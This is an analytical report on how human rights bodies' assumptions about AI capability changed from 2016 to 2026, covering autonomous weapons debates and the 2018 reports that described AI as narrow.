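# How human rights institutions' assumptions about AI capability changed from 2016 to 2026

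## The institutions, their documents and the kinds of AI they describe

Between 2016 and 2026, the human rights bodies of the United Nations (UN), the Council of Europe and non-governmental organisations regularly published texts on artificial intelligence (AI). The texts cover weapons that select their own targets, software that helps decide who receives a benefit, police use of algorithms, chatbots and, most recently, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. Each text makes a capability assumption, which is something it takes for granted about what AI can do, how independently it acts, or how soon that will change. Some texts state the assumption in a definition, while in others the reader has to infer it from the examples and the safeguards they call for.

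These assumptions affect how well a recommendation protects people. If a committee recommends that an official check every automated decision, it assumes that decisions arrive one at a time, slowly enough for an official to follow. When that stops being true, the recommendation still stands but protects fewer people. How much this matters depends partly on the legal force of the text.

### Who writes the texts, and what force they have

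Governments themselves negotiate in the Human Rights Council. The General Assembly elects the Council's 47 member states for three-year terms, and the Better World Campaign calls the Council the political arm of the UN's human rights machinery in *UN Explained 2025 Human Rights* (2025). A core group of states drafts each resolution, and the whole Council then adopts or rejects it. Resolutions do not bind states, but according to *Negotiating resolutions*, a guide from the International Service for Human Rights (ISHR), campaigners value them as a means of pressure because a vote in favour publicly commits a government.

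A resolution can also contribute to binding law, more slowly, through customary international law, which consists of rules that states generally follow and accept as law. In a 2025 report to the International Law Commission, the United Nations body that helps states codify international law, the Commission's rapporteur restated its position that a resolution cannot create a customary rule by itself, but may be evidence that one exists or help one develop.

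The Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR) is part of the UN Secretariat, and its staff, not governments, write its documents. The Geneva Internet Platform, which follows digital policy, describes OHCHR as secretariat to both the Council and the treaty committees. OHCHR also writes reports that the Council or the General Assembly requests, including a series on privacy in the digital age that addressed AI in 2021. These reports are advisory, so a government that disregards one breaks no rule by doing so, though it may be breaking the treaty that OHCHR was interpreting. In July 2024 OHCHR's Scott Campbell, assessing the work of his own system, told the Council that courts had used the UN system's analysis of digital technology and that this analysis had informed national policy, according to the Geneva Centre for Human Rights Advancement and Global Dialogue's *Presentation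 of OHCHR's Mapping Report on Human Rights* (2024).

A special rapporteur is an independent expert whom the Council appoints to write non-binding reports on one theme or country. In *Independent Human Rights Experts* (2025), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) counted 46 thematic and 14 country mandates, some held by working groups of five. The experts are not UN staff, receive no UN salary and serve for at most six years, so anyone who took up a mandate early in 2016 had left it before ChatGPT appeared. The regular UN budget is supposed to fund some staff support and two ten-day country visits a year for each mandate, which probably leaves little for testing AI systems.

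Ten committees of independent experts, called treaty bodies, monitor the core human rights treaties. They review reports from states, decide complaints from individuals where the state has accepted that procedure, and publish general comments on what a treaty requires. In 2020 the Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination used a general comment to address algorithmic profiling by police. General comments are not binding, as the treaties are on the states that joined them, but they carry more legal weight than most UN reports. In its Diallo judgment of 2010, the International Court of Justice gave "great weight" to a committee's interpretation. Sanchez Borjas (2025) argues in *The ICJ Climate Change Advisory Opinion and the UN Treaty Bodies* that the Court went further in July 2025, when it relied on the committees' reading of the rights to life and privacy without working out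 its own. The Court had earlier held that it need not follow the committees' interpretations. The Commission's rapporteur compares committee decisions on complaints to court rulings, and considers general comments closer to scholarly writing.

The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states separate from the European Union, adopts both binding and non-binding texts. Its conventions take their legal force from the consent of the states that join them, as a speaker explained at the Council of Europe's *Roundtable on Regulation in the 21st Century*. One of these is the 2024 Framework Convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Committee of Ministers, where member governments sit, also adopts recommendations. These are not binding, but the Committee may ask governments what they have done about them, according to the Council of Europe's *Information on Committee of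 Ministers' adopted texts*. The Parliamentary Assembly sends its own recommendations to the Committee, which should reply within six months whenever possible.

Reports by human rights organisations such as Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch have no official standing and rely on evidence and publicity for their influence. Courts can still cite private texts. In a boundary case between Botswana and Namibia, the International Court of Justice referred to a draft on river navigation that the Institute of International Law, a private society, had adopted in 1887.

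Nearly all of this writing is advice, so a bad assumption in it is easier to correct than one in a treaty. A rapporteur can make the correction in the next annual report. To change a treaty, states have to agree on new wording and then consent to it, which gives its drafters a reason to keep technical detail out.

### The kinds of AI

The meaning of "AI" has changed, so two documents can use the term for very different things. In 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts. The panel's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes the term as a moving target that has shifted from hand-written symbolic rules to machine learning, then to generative and agentic systems.

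Narrow AI is AI built for one task or domain. The standard example is a chess program, which is also the example used in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey with advisers from more than 30 countries.

A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that others can adapt to many uses its developer did not fix in advance. The term comes from *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), which gives GPT-3, a language model from the American company OpenAI, as one example. The paper stresses that the underlying techniques had existed for decades and that the novelty lay in scale and in the range of things one model could do.

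Generative AI produces text, images, sound, video or code. Midjourney, which makes pictures from written descriptions, is an example.

An AI agent plans and takes a series of actions towards a goal, using tools, with little human direction. For example, Claude Code, made by the company Anthropic, writes software, runs it and fixes what fails.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or surpasses people across most intellectual tasks, though definitions vary. Bengio and colleagues require this across all or almost all cognitive tasks, and in February 2026 they still called AGI hypothetical. Under their definition, an example would be a single system that could do the work of both a judge and a research chemist as well as people in those jobs do.

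These categories overlap. GPT-5 is a foundation model, while ChatGPT is a product that combines several models with a chat window, web access and filters. Developers can also turn a model into an agent by adding "scaffolding", software that lets it plan and use tools. Scaffolding can therefore change how independently AI acts without changing the model, and an assessment of the model alone will miss this. Narrow AI is also hard to separate from general-purpose AI. Bengio and colleagues class AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose, although it seems to do one task, predicting the structures of biological molecules, because researchers can adapt such models to other problems in biology.

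Human rights texts also often use the term "automated decision-making" for the use of software to make or prepare decisions about people, such as who receives a benefit. The term covers any technology used this way, from a simple scoring formula to a foundation model.

### What AI could do, 2016 to 2026

- March 2016: AlphaGo, a program from Google's laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, by four games to one. It could do nothing else.
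- 2020: OpenAI introduced GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. Users could instruct it in ordinary language, and it did passable work on many tasks for which nobody had explicitly trained it, as the researchers behind *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* noted.
- November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT, which put a language model behind a simple chat window. By the United Nations panel's account it reached 100 million users in two months.
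- 2025: AI systems from Google and OpenAI solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at the level of a human gold medallist.
- February 2026: Bengio and colleagues reported that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. A year earlier the figure had been under ten minutes.
- July 2026: The United Nations panel cited a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems could complete had been doubling every four to seven months. If that continued, the panel wrote, agents would soon finish work that takes programmers days or weeks.
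- December 2026: The strongest agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

The February and December entries should not be read as a single trend, because "often" is a lower standard than "reliably". The doubling rate is more useful to people drafting rules. If task length doubles every seven months, it more than triples in a year and grows about elevenfold over a two-year negotiation. If it doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year and 64-fold in two. Rules that describe the agents available when the negotiation starts will therefore be out of date by the time it ends.

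That arithmetic holds only for the software tasks the study measured and does not show that agents improved equally fast at weighing an asylum claim. Bengio and colleagues call current abilities "jagged" because early in 2026 leading systems answered expert science questions but still failed to recover from basic errors in longer tasks. They also warn that test results often overstate practical usefulness.

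The best available system is only one standard for judging assumptions about AI capability. Human rights bodies often write about software that a welfare office or a police force already uses, which can be years behind the leading laboratories' systems. Use also varies between countries. Over a billion people used conversational AI every week by July 2026, but in February of that year Bengio and colleagues estimated that adoption was probably below 10 per cent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. An assumption that AI was limited may therefore have been correct for the software in a welfare office but wrong for the systems in leading laboratories.

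### Four questions for every document

1. What range of tasks do the authors think AI can do?
2. How independently do they think it acts?
3. What change do they expect, and when?
4. Which rule or recommendation rests on those answers?

A document's definitions and examples usually show the range of tasks that AI is assumed to perform. Its assumed independence can be judged from the role left to people: whether a person makes the decision with help from software, approves what the software proposes, or only hears about the outcome afterwards. How AI is expected to change is harder to determine, because many documents describe the present and give no dates. The same mandate can produce texts about the future and texts about the present. In 2017 the special rapporteur on extreme poverty wrote about a future in which automation threatens people's income, and in 2019 about the digital systems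 that welfare states were already introducing.

The last question can be answered by changing the assumption about AI capability and checking whether the recommendation still works. A ban on using AI to score citizens by their political opinions would still work after almost any advance in capability, because the objection is to the purpose. A duty to explain each decision to the person it affects depends more on the assumption, because it works well for a formula with ten inputs but badly for an agent that took four hundred steps.

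Human rights law applies to whatever a state or company does, with any tool, so a ban on discrimination still applies when the software improves. In its 2024 survey of the UN system's work, OHCHR came close to the view that AI capability therefore hardly matters. As Campbell presented it, gaps in protection came from poor implementation, not missing obligations. But capability matters for implementation, because an official has to know what a system can do in order to inspect it, limit it or offer a remedy.

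The United Nations panel's report describes general-purpose systems that perform a wide variety of tasks and agents that act with little or no oversight, and it cites a measured rate of change. It recommends no rules because the panel's mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it, so the lack of recommendations is not evidence about its members' foresight.

### Silence and error

The same caution applies to technologies that a document leaves out. In 2015 the Human Rights Council created the post of special rapporteur on the right to privacy, and its holders have since written about surveillance, health data and contact tracing during the COVID-19 pandemic. If one of their reports doesn't mention autonomous weapons or the effect of AI on jobs, the reason may be that the mandate is privacy. The rapporteur may have expected rapid progress in AI but had no reason to write about it.

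A claim can be called an error only if events can contradict it. A report from the late 2010s that described the systems then in use as built for single tasks would have been fair. If it had predicted that AI would remain so for decades, ChatGPT would have proved it wrong within a few years. A definition that presents single-task systems as all there is to AI falls between these two cases. It predicts nothing, but any rule that depends on it fails once the definition no longer fits the technology.

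Omissions are stronger evidence of an institution's assumptions about AI when a report's remit is broad. A report on AI and human rights in general could cover any kind of system, so if all its examples are of one kind, that is some evidence of what the institution thought AI was. It is weaker evidence than a stated forecast, because word limits and the cases that victims bring forward also affect the choice of examples.

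A document may also omit a kind of AI because of the mandate it was written under. OHCHR officials told the GAO that the UN encourages states not to make mandates too specific, but the states settle the final wording. When the Council extends a mandate, any member state can propose changes to it. Such changes can fix a gap that the mandate caused, but better forecasting would not have prevented it.

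## Autonomous weapons: a debate that began with machines acting alone

Human rights organisations began calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons in 2012, when, by their own account, none existed. The first major text was *Losing Humanity* (2012), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. Christof Heyns, then the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, took the subject to the Human Rights Council in his *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013). Human Rights Watch and the clinic answered 16 objections to a ban in *Making the Case* (2016). The Human Rights Committee, the treaty body for civil and political rights, included a short passage on autonomous weapons in General Comment 36 (2018), its interpretation of the right to life.

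### Definitions, dates and limits

| Text | What makes a weapon autonomous | Expected arrival | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Watch, 2012 | It can select and engage targets without human intervention, or under supervision too limited to matter | Within 20 to 30 years, according to some military and robotics experts | A treaty banning development, production and use |
| Heyns, 2013 | Once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention | No date | National moratoria, from testing through to use, until states agree on an international framework |
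| Human Rights Watch, 2016 | It selects and engages targets without meaningful human control over individual attacks | No date | The same treaty ban |
| Human Rights Committee, 2018 | No definition | No date | No development and operation unless it is clear that use would comply with the right to life and other international law |

The first three texts define autonomy by how independently a machine acts, not by how intelligent it is. Heyns wrote that autonomy in a robot was nothing like free will, and that "strong artificial intelligence" was not yet in prospect. He had in mind a narrow weapon system that acts alone.

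Human Rights Watch sorted robotic weapons by a person's place in the decision "loop". A weapon with a human in the loop fires only on command. One with a human on the loop can fire by itself, but a supervisor can override it. With a human out of the loop, nobody intervenes. Both Human Rights Watch and Heyns counted a weapon as fully autonomous if its supervisor had no real power to override it. Heyns explained that a supervisor may lack this power because the robot may decide in nanoseconds and the supervisor may have no practical access to the information behind the decision.

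Heyns stated in 2013 that nobody had yet deployed robots with full lethal autonomy, but his list of existing systems includes Israel's Harpy, a "fire-and-forget" weapon that finds and destroys radar emitters. The Harpy seems to meet the definition he adopted. On this reading, armies still lacked a machine that could choose people as targets in unpredictable surroundings.

Only the 2012 text gives a timeframe, which works out to 2032 to 2042. Less than four years later, *New report calls for ban on 'killer robots' amid UN meeting* (2016), a news article on another Human Rights Watch publication, cited experts who thought the technology was "only years away". Heyns thought it almost impossible to judge how close fully autonomous robots were, because the technology was developing exponentially.

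Heyns argued that states should act without knowing when the weapons would arrive, citing David Collingridge's 1980 book on the control of technology. Before a technology exists, people know too little about its risks to regulate it well. Once it exists, its availability and the interests behind it may prevent them from controlling it. Heyns wanted states to regulate with limited knowledge rather than risk losing the chance to control the weapons. He also pointed out that estimates of the weapons' future role would influence investment in them, so a forecast could help to bring about what it predicted.

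### Judgement, responsibility and dignity

The argument from human judgement starts from two rules of international humanitarian law, the law that governs armed conflict. The rule of distinction forbids attacks on civilians. The rule of proportionality requires an attacker to weigh expected harm to civilians against expected military advantage, which lawyers assess by asking what a reasonable military commander would have done. Human Rights Watch argued that a soldier has to understand intentions to tell a frightened civilian from a dangerous fighter, and that a robot could not do so. In 2016 the organization thought it "highly unlikely" that technology could ever replicate all the human characteristics needed.

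This claim about capability assumed that machines follow rules written in advance. In 2012 Human Rights Watch explained robotic "thinking" as the processing of if-then commands, and in 2016 it wrote that machines "must be programmed in advance". By then the idea was out of date. AlphaGo, which had beaten Lee Sedol nine months earlier, had learned to play largely from recorded games and from games against itself. In a later report on autonomous weapons, Human Rights Watch wrote that developers could not pre-program or train such systems for every situation. The organisation had updated its account of the technology but kept its conclusion. That conclusion may still be right, since interpreting a written conversation well does not show that an AI system can recognise a surrendering soldier through a drone's camera.

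Heyns made a weaker claim that has held up better. He expected autonomous weapons to comply with the law in some situations, such as when a system on a traditional battlefield only returns fire, but he doubted that they could tell a civilian holding a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes.

The argument about responsibility is that it would be hard to hold anyone accountable for an unlawful killing by an autonomous weapon. A robot has no criminal intent, and a court cannot meaningfully punish it. A commander is liable for a subordinate's crime only if he or she knew or should have known of it and failed to prevent or punish it, which is hard to show when the machine's behaviour was unforeseeable. The programmer may not have foreseen it either. Victims could sue the manufacturer, but Human Rights Watch noted that such cases are expensive and that governments and many of their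 military contractors have immunity, and it called the obstacles insurmountable.

Heyns agreed that a weapon for which nobody can be responsible should be unlawful, but he saw possible remedies. States could assign responsibility before deployment, divide it among several people, or require the weapon to record its operations so that they could review every lethal use. Whether these proposals would make someone responsible remains open, and greater capability would not settle the question, because a more capable weapon might make fewer mistakes but be harder for its commander to predict.

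Heyns called dignity the overriding consideration. He asked whether it was inherently wrong to let a machine decide whom to kill, even if autonomous weapons obeyed the law and saved lives on average. On this view, a human must make that decision and bear its moral burden, even when the target is an enemy fighter. He wrote that machines "lack morality and mortality". No advance in AI can refute this argument, though people can reject its premise. A ban based on dignity therefore does not depend on forecasts of AI capability, unlike a ban based on poor targeting, which would lose its basis if targeting became good enough.

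### The case that such weapons could save civilians

Supporters of the technology compared robots with actual soldiers, who make mistakes and commit crimes. They argued that robots do not rape or kill out of panic or revenge. A robot can also move closer to an unknown person and wait until fired upon, while a soldier may shoot first to survive. The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed building an "ethical governor" into military robots to keep them within the law. Heyns reported all of this, and also the argument that states might have a duty to use robots if they complied with the law better than soldiers.

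Human Rights Watch replied that emotions also restrain killing. Soldiers who identify with civilians are more reluctant to harm them, and a dictator with robot troops need not fear that they will refuse to fire on a crowd. It also argued that leaders would go to war more readily if their own troops were safe. Heyns concluded that total casualties could therefore rise even if each conflict caused fewer.

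Some supporters suggested allowing autonomous weapons only where there are few civilians, such as in deserts or under the sea. Human Rights Watch responded with the example of cluster munitions, whose defenders had also described attacks on isolated desert targets. Armed forces later used them widely in populated areas, in Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. This is good evidence of how armies behave once they own a weapon, but it does not show that autonomous weapons would be as indiscriminate as cluster munitions. Neither side had data from the use of fully autonomous weapons against people, so both were relying on predictions about civilian harm.

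The humanitarian argument carried weight in the UN Human Rights Committee. According to its *Summary record of the 3481st meeting* (2018), Yuval Shany, who was in charge of the draft, did not think autonomous weapons were by definition less compatible with the right to life than weapons in human hands. He said that such systems could sometimes be more precise, and that in many areas their judgement was not inferior to that of humans. Heyns, by then a member, said that individual members might favour a complete ban but that there was no consensus for one. He also wanted a text that would remain relevant for 10 or 20 years.

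The members removed the word "fully" from "fully autonomous weapons systems", which Shany said would broaden the scope of the text. In April 2018, he summed up the condition they had settled on, that states should not develop "or" operate such weapons unless their use conformed with the law. The text adopted that autumn uses "and" instead of "or", so a government could argue that it does not restrict developing such weapons without operating them.

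A condition of this kind works well even when forecasts are poor, because it puts the burden of proof on the state that wants the weapon, whenever the weapon arrives and whatever it can do. Heyns had taken the same approach in 2013. The weakness of the Committee's condition is that it does not specify who decides whether a weapon complies, or by what test.

### Weapons and negotiations in late 2026

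Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, spoke of such weapons as a present danger in *HRC 63* (2026), his opening statement to the Human Rights Council on 7 September. He cited reports that Russia had launched fully autonomous drones that killed three Ukrainians the month before, and that Ukraine had field-tested similar weapons. He joined the calls for an urgent prohibition of weapons that can kill without human involvement. (In the same speech he also raised the existential risk from advanced AI.)

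In the recording, Türk did not say that his office had confirmed the reports or explain how the drones chose their targets. If the reports are accurate, these weapons killed people about six years before the earliest development date that experts forecast in *Losing Humanity* (2012), though three deaths and some field tests do not amount to common use.

States have meanwhile discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate binding rules. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). The conference instead agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status remains open.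 *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (Jurist, 2026) also attributes the failure to opposition from Russia and the United States. Talks will continue until 2028 (Stanciuc, 2026, *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*).

More than 100 states had wanted new law, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to negotiate a treaty within one year. The conference works by consensus, so the majority could not outvote the objectors. Early warnings had put the subject on the agenda, but fourteen years after *Losing Humanity* there was still no binding rule.

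### Why the warning stayed within weapons policy

Human rights reports on civilian AI, which began to appear in large numbers in 2018, did not take up this concern with machines acting alone. Some of Heyns's points could have supported a wider warning. He noted that the same robotic platform can serve civilian and military purposes, and that military technology moves easily into civilian life. His point about the powerless supervisor applies equally to an official who approves hundreds of automated benefit decisions a day.

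However, he treated civilian machines as a reassuring contrast to weapons. He wrote that people mostly let machines decide where a task needs only mechanical observation, such as line calls in sport, and not where it needs value judgements with far-reaching consequences, as in court cases. The comparison left out software that advises a judge or an official who then formally decides. A debate about machines acting alone probably had little to offer people who were studying such software, though this is an inference.

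States first discussed fully autonomous weapons in an international forum at the Human Rights Council on 30 May 2013, according to Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*. That November, 117 parties to the conventional weapons treaty agreed to hold their own meeting of experts, as Human Rights Watch recounts in *Shaking the Foundations*. Heyns had devoted most of his 2013 report to the subject. His next annual report to the Council had only a brief section and one recommendation on it, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2014). In 2018 some states told the Human Rights Committee that new weapons were a matter for humanitarian law and not for the Committee. One member, Olivier de Frouville, urged caution because the Committee had no experience of the subject and others were already discussing it. The move to the weapons treaty probably drew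 expertise and attention away from the human rights system, although that is an inference not found in these sources.

The concern spread to policing, but it was still about machines that use force. ICLA's *Prof Christof Heyns placed the issue of autonomous weapon systems* quotes Heyns as saying in 2014 that he might have underestimated how soon highly autonomous weapons would reach law enforcement. Human Rights Watch later argued that such weapons would struggle to tell peaceful protesters from violent ones.

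Lack of contact between specialists cannot fully explain why the two subjects stayed separate. Philip Alston, who held the mandate on unlawful killings before Heyns, called in 2010 for an expert group on robotic weapons. He later became special rapporteur on extreme poverty and wrote the 2019 report on digital welfare states. His work on both subjects suggests that they were kept separate more by the division of mandates than by ignorance. The separation may also have been reasonable at the time, because the welfare software of 2019 did not act alone in the way Heyns had feared weapons would.

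## The 2018 reports that treated AI as narrow

Between April and November 2018, human rights organisations and one UN expert published four texts on civilian AI. The texts dealt mainly with software that companies and governments already used, such as search engines, content filters and risk-scoring tools in criminal courts, whereas the weapons debate had been about machines acting alone.

In April 2018, ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for freedom of expression, and Privacy International, which campaigns for the right to privacy, published *Privacy and Freedom of Expression in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. In May, Amnesty International and the digital rights organisation Access Now launched the *Toronto Declaration* on discrimination by machine-learning systems, which find patterns in data instead of following rules written by a programmer. In August, Kaye (2018), the UN special rapporteur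 on freedom of opinion and expression, reported to the General Assembly in *Promotion and protection of the right to freedom of opinion and expression*. In November, Access Now published *Human Rights in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of how AI affects most of the main human rights, with Lindsey Andersen as lead author.

Kaye, Andersen and the two campaigning organisations all told their readers that AGI was far off. Their footnotes show where they got the idea.

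### From an essay to a UN report

Kaye wrote that popular culture often suggests society is heading towards AGI, which he called "a still-distant capability". His footnote cites only the paper by ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International. The two organisations had called AGI "decades away, if not entirely implausible", citing only a May 2016 magazine essay by Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Oxford.

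In *Should we be afraid of AI?*, Floridi (2016) argued that "true AI" was logically possible but "utterly implausible". He wrote that nobody knew how to begin engineering it, partly because scientists understood so little about the brain, and that exponential growth in computing could level off. He also argued that success at narrow tasks did not bring true AI closer, just as climbing a tree is the end of a journey rather than a small step towards the Moon.

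Floridi's 2016 essay supports the word "implausible", but the estimate of "decades" appears to be the two organisations' own. The essay does mention decades in a quotation from Bill Gates, who expected superintelligence to become a concern a few decades after machines had started doing many human jobs, but Floridi quoted Gates to disagree with him. Floridi mocked believers in superintelligence for preferring dates near enough to worry people but too distant for anyone to prove them wrong. A year earlier, in *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L*, he had also warned against trusting experts' predictions about technology.

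The subject also changed from one source to the next. Floridi used "true AI" to mean machines that think and know things as people do, like HAL 9000 in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He expected real machines to take over more and more human tasks without becoming intelligent. ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International wrote about AGI, which they defined as a system that displays intelligence across multiple domains, can learn new skills, and mimics or surpasses human intelligence. They wrote that AGI might lead to a "singularity", a period of runaway technological growth, and that "this" was decades away. It is unclear whether "this" meant AGI or the singularity. Kaye used "singularity", in brackets, as another name for AGI.

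The difference matters because a system could do most human work without understanding any of it. Many people would call such a system AGI, and Floridi's 2016 argument does not rule it out. He later blurred the distinction himself by listing AGI among the other names for true AI in *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI* (Floridi, 2022).

The essay was also one side of a dispute. Simeone (2022) quotes a 2017 article in the Italian edition of Wired that described experts as divided and placed Floridi opposite Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who had warned that AI could threaten human existence. Floridi (2016) made a similar case in the Financial Times, in *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines*. A reply published by The Next Web (2016) objected that something that has not happened yet may still happen. This objection is weak because it applies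 to almost anything. A stronger one is that Floridi thought engineers would need to understand intelligence before they could build it, but developers of language models later obtained a wide range of abilities largely by increasing scale, without first explaining how the brain works.

Andersen made almost the same statement about AGI but cited a different source, a White House report of October 2016. MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, quotes the relevant passage in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). According to the White House, private-sector experts agreed that general AI was at least decades away, and attempts to reach it by expanding narrow AI had "made little headway".

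Kaye's statement was therefore a common view, and he could have supported it better. AI researchers had given dates and probabilities in a 2016 survey. A diplomat who followed his footnotes would instead have found a philosophical argument with no estimate of when AGI might arrive.

### Kaye's definition of AI

Kaye defined AI as a "constellation" of processes and technologies that let computers support or take over "specific tasks otherwise performed by humans", such as decision-making and problem-solving. OHCHR reused this definition in 2021.

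The definition does not by itself restrict AI to narrow systems, since translating a letter is a specific task even if the same system can also write a contract and correct computer code. The restriction comes in the next paragraph, where Kaye described narrow AI as systems that perform "programmed tasks" in "specific domains" and expected advances in narrow AI to continue "for the foreseeable future". His examples were voice assistants, customer service chatbots, translation tools, self-driving cars, search engines and mapping services. A drafter who copied the definition would have had a text that still worked for ChatGPT, unless they also copied the next paragraph.

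In that paragraph Kaye also wrote that people play a critical role "in all circumstances", including in defining what an AI application is meant to achieve. He added that they "always determine the application and use of AI outputs", including how far those outputs replace human decisions.

Four paragraphs later, Kaye described adaptability, one of three features of AI that he thought deserved particular scrutiny. Machine-learning systems can identify new problems and develop new answers, and they may reach conclusions their programmers did not foresee. He wrote that as people are "progressively excluded from defining the objectives and outputs", it becomes harder to foresee harm, explain a system's results, hold anyone accountable for them or provide a remedy.

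Taken literally, the passages conflict, because people cannot define the objectives in all circumstances if they are losing that role. The passages could be reconciled if the claim about control describes 2018 and the one on adaptability describes a trend, although "always" is an odd word for a situation that is already changing.

The claim about control can also be read as a statement about responsibility. If a company lets a content filter delete posts without review, people at the company have chosen to let the filter make those decisions. In that sense they determined how to use its outputs, and the company is answerable for the result. This reading fits Kaye's wording better, because he included the replacement of human decisions among the things that people determine. The passage on adaptability then shows why the company may struggle to explain that result.

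Even on this reading, Kaye's own evidence shows that the human role may be small. He reported that large social media platforms considered human review increasingly infeasible at their scale, and that people who review a machine's decisions tend to defer to them. Heyns had made the same point about people who supervise weapons but have no real power to intervene.

The legal part of Kaye's report does not depend on which reading is correct. He wrote that states must ensure that AI complies with human rights law, and that companies should look for harm before and during a system's use and offer remedies. Those duties apply to whoever designs or deploys a system, even if nobody can predict what it will do. Remedies are harder to provide in that case, because people need to know how a decision was made to challenge it.

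Kaye's account of adaptability has held up better than his account of narrow AI. It more closely matches the agents of 2026, which choose their own steps towards a goal, than the content filters of 2018. Although Kaye described the direction of AI development well, he was writing about systems that find patterns in data and did not mention software that carries out long tasks by itself.

### The four texts compared

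| Text | Range of tasks | Independence | Expected change | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International | Narrow domains, especially tasks done by machine learning | Varies with the system | AGI decades away or implausible | Transparency, accountability, a review of existing laws, and research on actual harm |
| *Toronto Declaration* | Anything done by machine learning | Creators and operators stay responsible | Growing capability and use, with no date | Protection against discrimination |
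| Kaye | Specific tasks in specific domains | People decide how to use outputs but are losing control over objectives | More advances in narrow AI, with AGI still distant | Due diligence, continuing review and remedies |
| Andersen | Single tasks | Varies, but a person should always be in the loop | AGI at least decades away, with many new uses of AI before then | Data protection law, impact assessments, human oversight and explanations |

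*The Toronto Declaration* (Access Now, 2018) avoids treating AI as narrow by addressing a technique, machine learning. Its preamble begins with machine-learning systems that "advance in capability and increase in use". Developers build foundation models with machine learning, so the Declaration covers them without any change to its wording. The text published by Amnesty International (2021) explains that the Declaration focuses on equality and non-discrimination, and rules on these do not depend on how capable the software is.

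The Toronto Declaration's supporters place responsibility firmly on people. *Human rights and AI*, a page on the Declaration's website, rejects as a myth the idea that "black box" systems, which do not show how they reach a result, are unknowable. The supporters' point about responsibility holds even if the page is wrong about the technology, because a company that sells a system it cannot explain has still chosen to sell it.

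Andersen's recommendations depend more on what AI can do. Andersen described the AI then in use as "single-task" and advised governments to avoid any system that a person cannot meaningfully understand. To show that useful explanations were possible, Andersen gave the example of software that ranks university applicants, which might report that 20 per cent of a ranking came from school grades, 25 per cent from standardised tests and 10 per cent from the school's standing.

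That works for a score built from a list of factors, but a language model that drafts a letter refusing a benefit has no comparable list. Andersen's rule would keep such models out of government altogether if applied strictly, and would let officials accept any plausible explanation the model produced if applied loosely. The difficulty was already visible in 2018, when Andersen reported that Google's engineers could not find out why the company's photo software had labelled some pictures of Black people as gorillas.

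Other recommendations in the same survey hold up well because they don't require the system to be narrow. Andersen wanted governments to publish the purpose of a system when buying it, have independent experts test it, and stop using it if the risk to human rights became too high. Andersen also wanted impact assessments to continue throughout a system's life, which matters more for a general-purpose model because officials can find new uses for it after the purchase.

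### Reasons for concentrating on existing systems

ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International argued that the main problems with AI came from its everyday use, not from "a super-intelligent machine dominating humanity". They said public discussion of general AI drew attention and money away from current problems and towards "hypothetical dystopian scenarios". They also wanted to widen a debate about safety in electricity grids and water supplies to cover areas where AI affects human rights.

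Kaye's reasons had more to do with his mandate. He chose three uses of AI that affect what people can say and find online: content ranking, content removal, and targeted advertising. He called his recommendations preliminary. Andersen also called the survey preliminary, because AI was at an early stage and nobody yet knew what it would mean for society.

The US government had taken a similar position in 2016, when the White House wrote in a report that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy" (quoted in Engadget's *The White House reveals proposals to research and fund AI*, 2016). But as MIRI pointed out, the White House also recommended investing in research on longer-term capabilities. Andersen made the same distinction, proposing rules for existing systems and joint research by states, companies, academics and campaigners on future ones.

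There was plenty of evidence of harm from existing systems. Andersen cited an investigation of software that American courts used to predict reoffending. Only 61 per cent of the defendants whom the software classified as likely to reoffend were later arrested for another crime. YouTube had removed more than 100,000 videos documenting atrocities in Syria, some of them the only evidence of serious crimes. Kaye reported that an Instagram filter treated the word "Mexican" as a slur because its training data often linked it with "illegal".

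Andersen also used simple arithmetic to show that a system can do widespread harm without being very intelligent or even very inaccurate. About 75.9 million people arrived in the United States in 2016. If border officials checked them all with facial recognition that was 99.9 per cent accurate, the software would misidentify 75,900 people. Greater accuracy would reduce that number, but wider use of the software could raise it again.

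All this was a good reason to deal with existing harm first, and the organisations did not need their forecast about AGI to make that argument. A defendant whom software has wrongly labelled dangerous needs a remedy whether AGI is five or fifty years away.

ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International contrasted everyday software with a superintelligent machine and gave good reasons for writing about the software. But they did not consider the kind of system that came next, which could do hundreds of different tasks while remaining far from superintelligent.

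### Warnings that proved right

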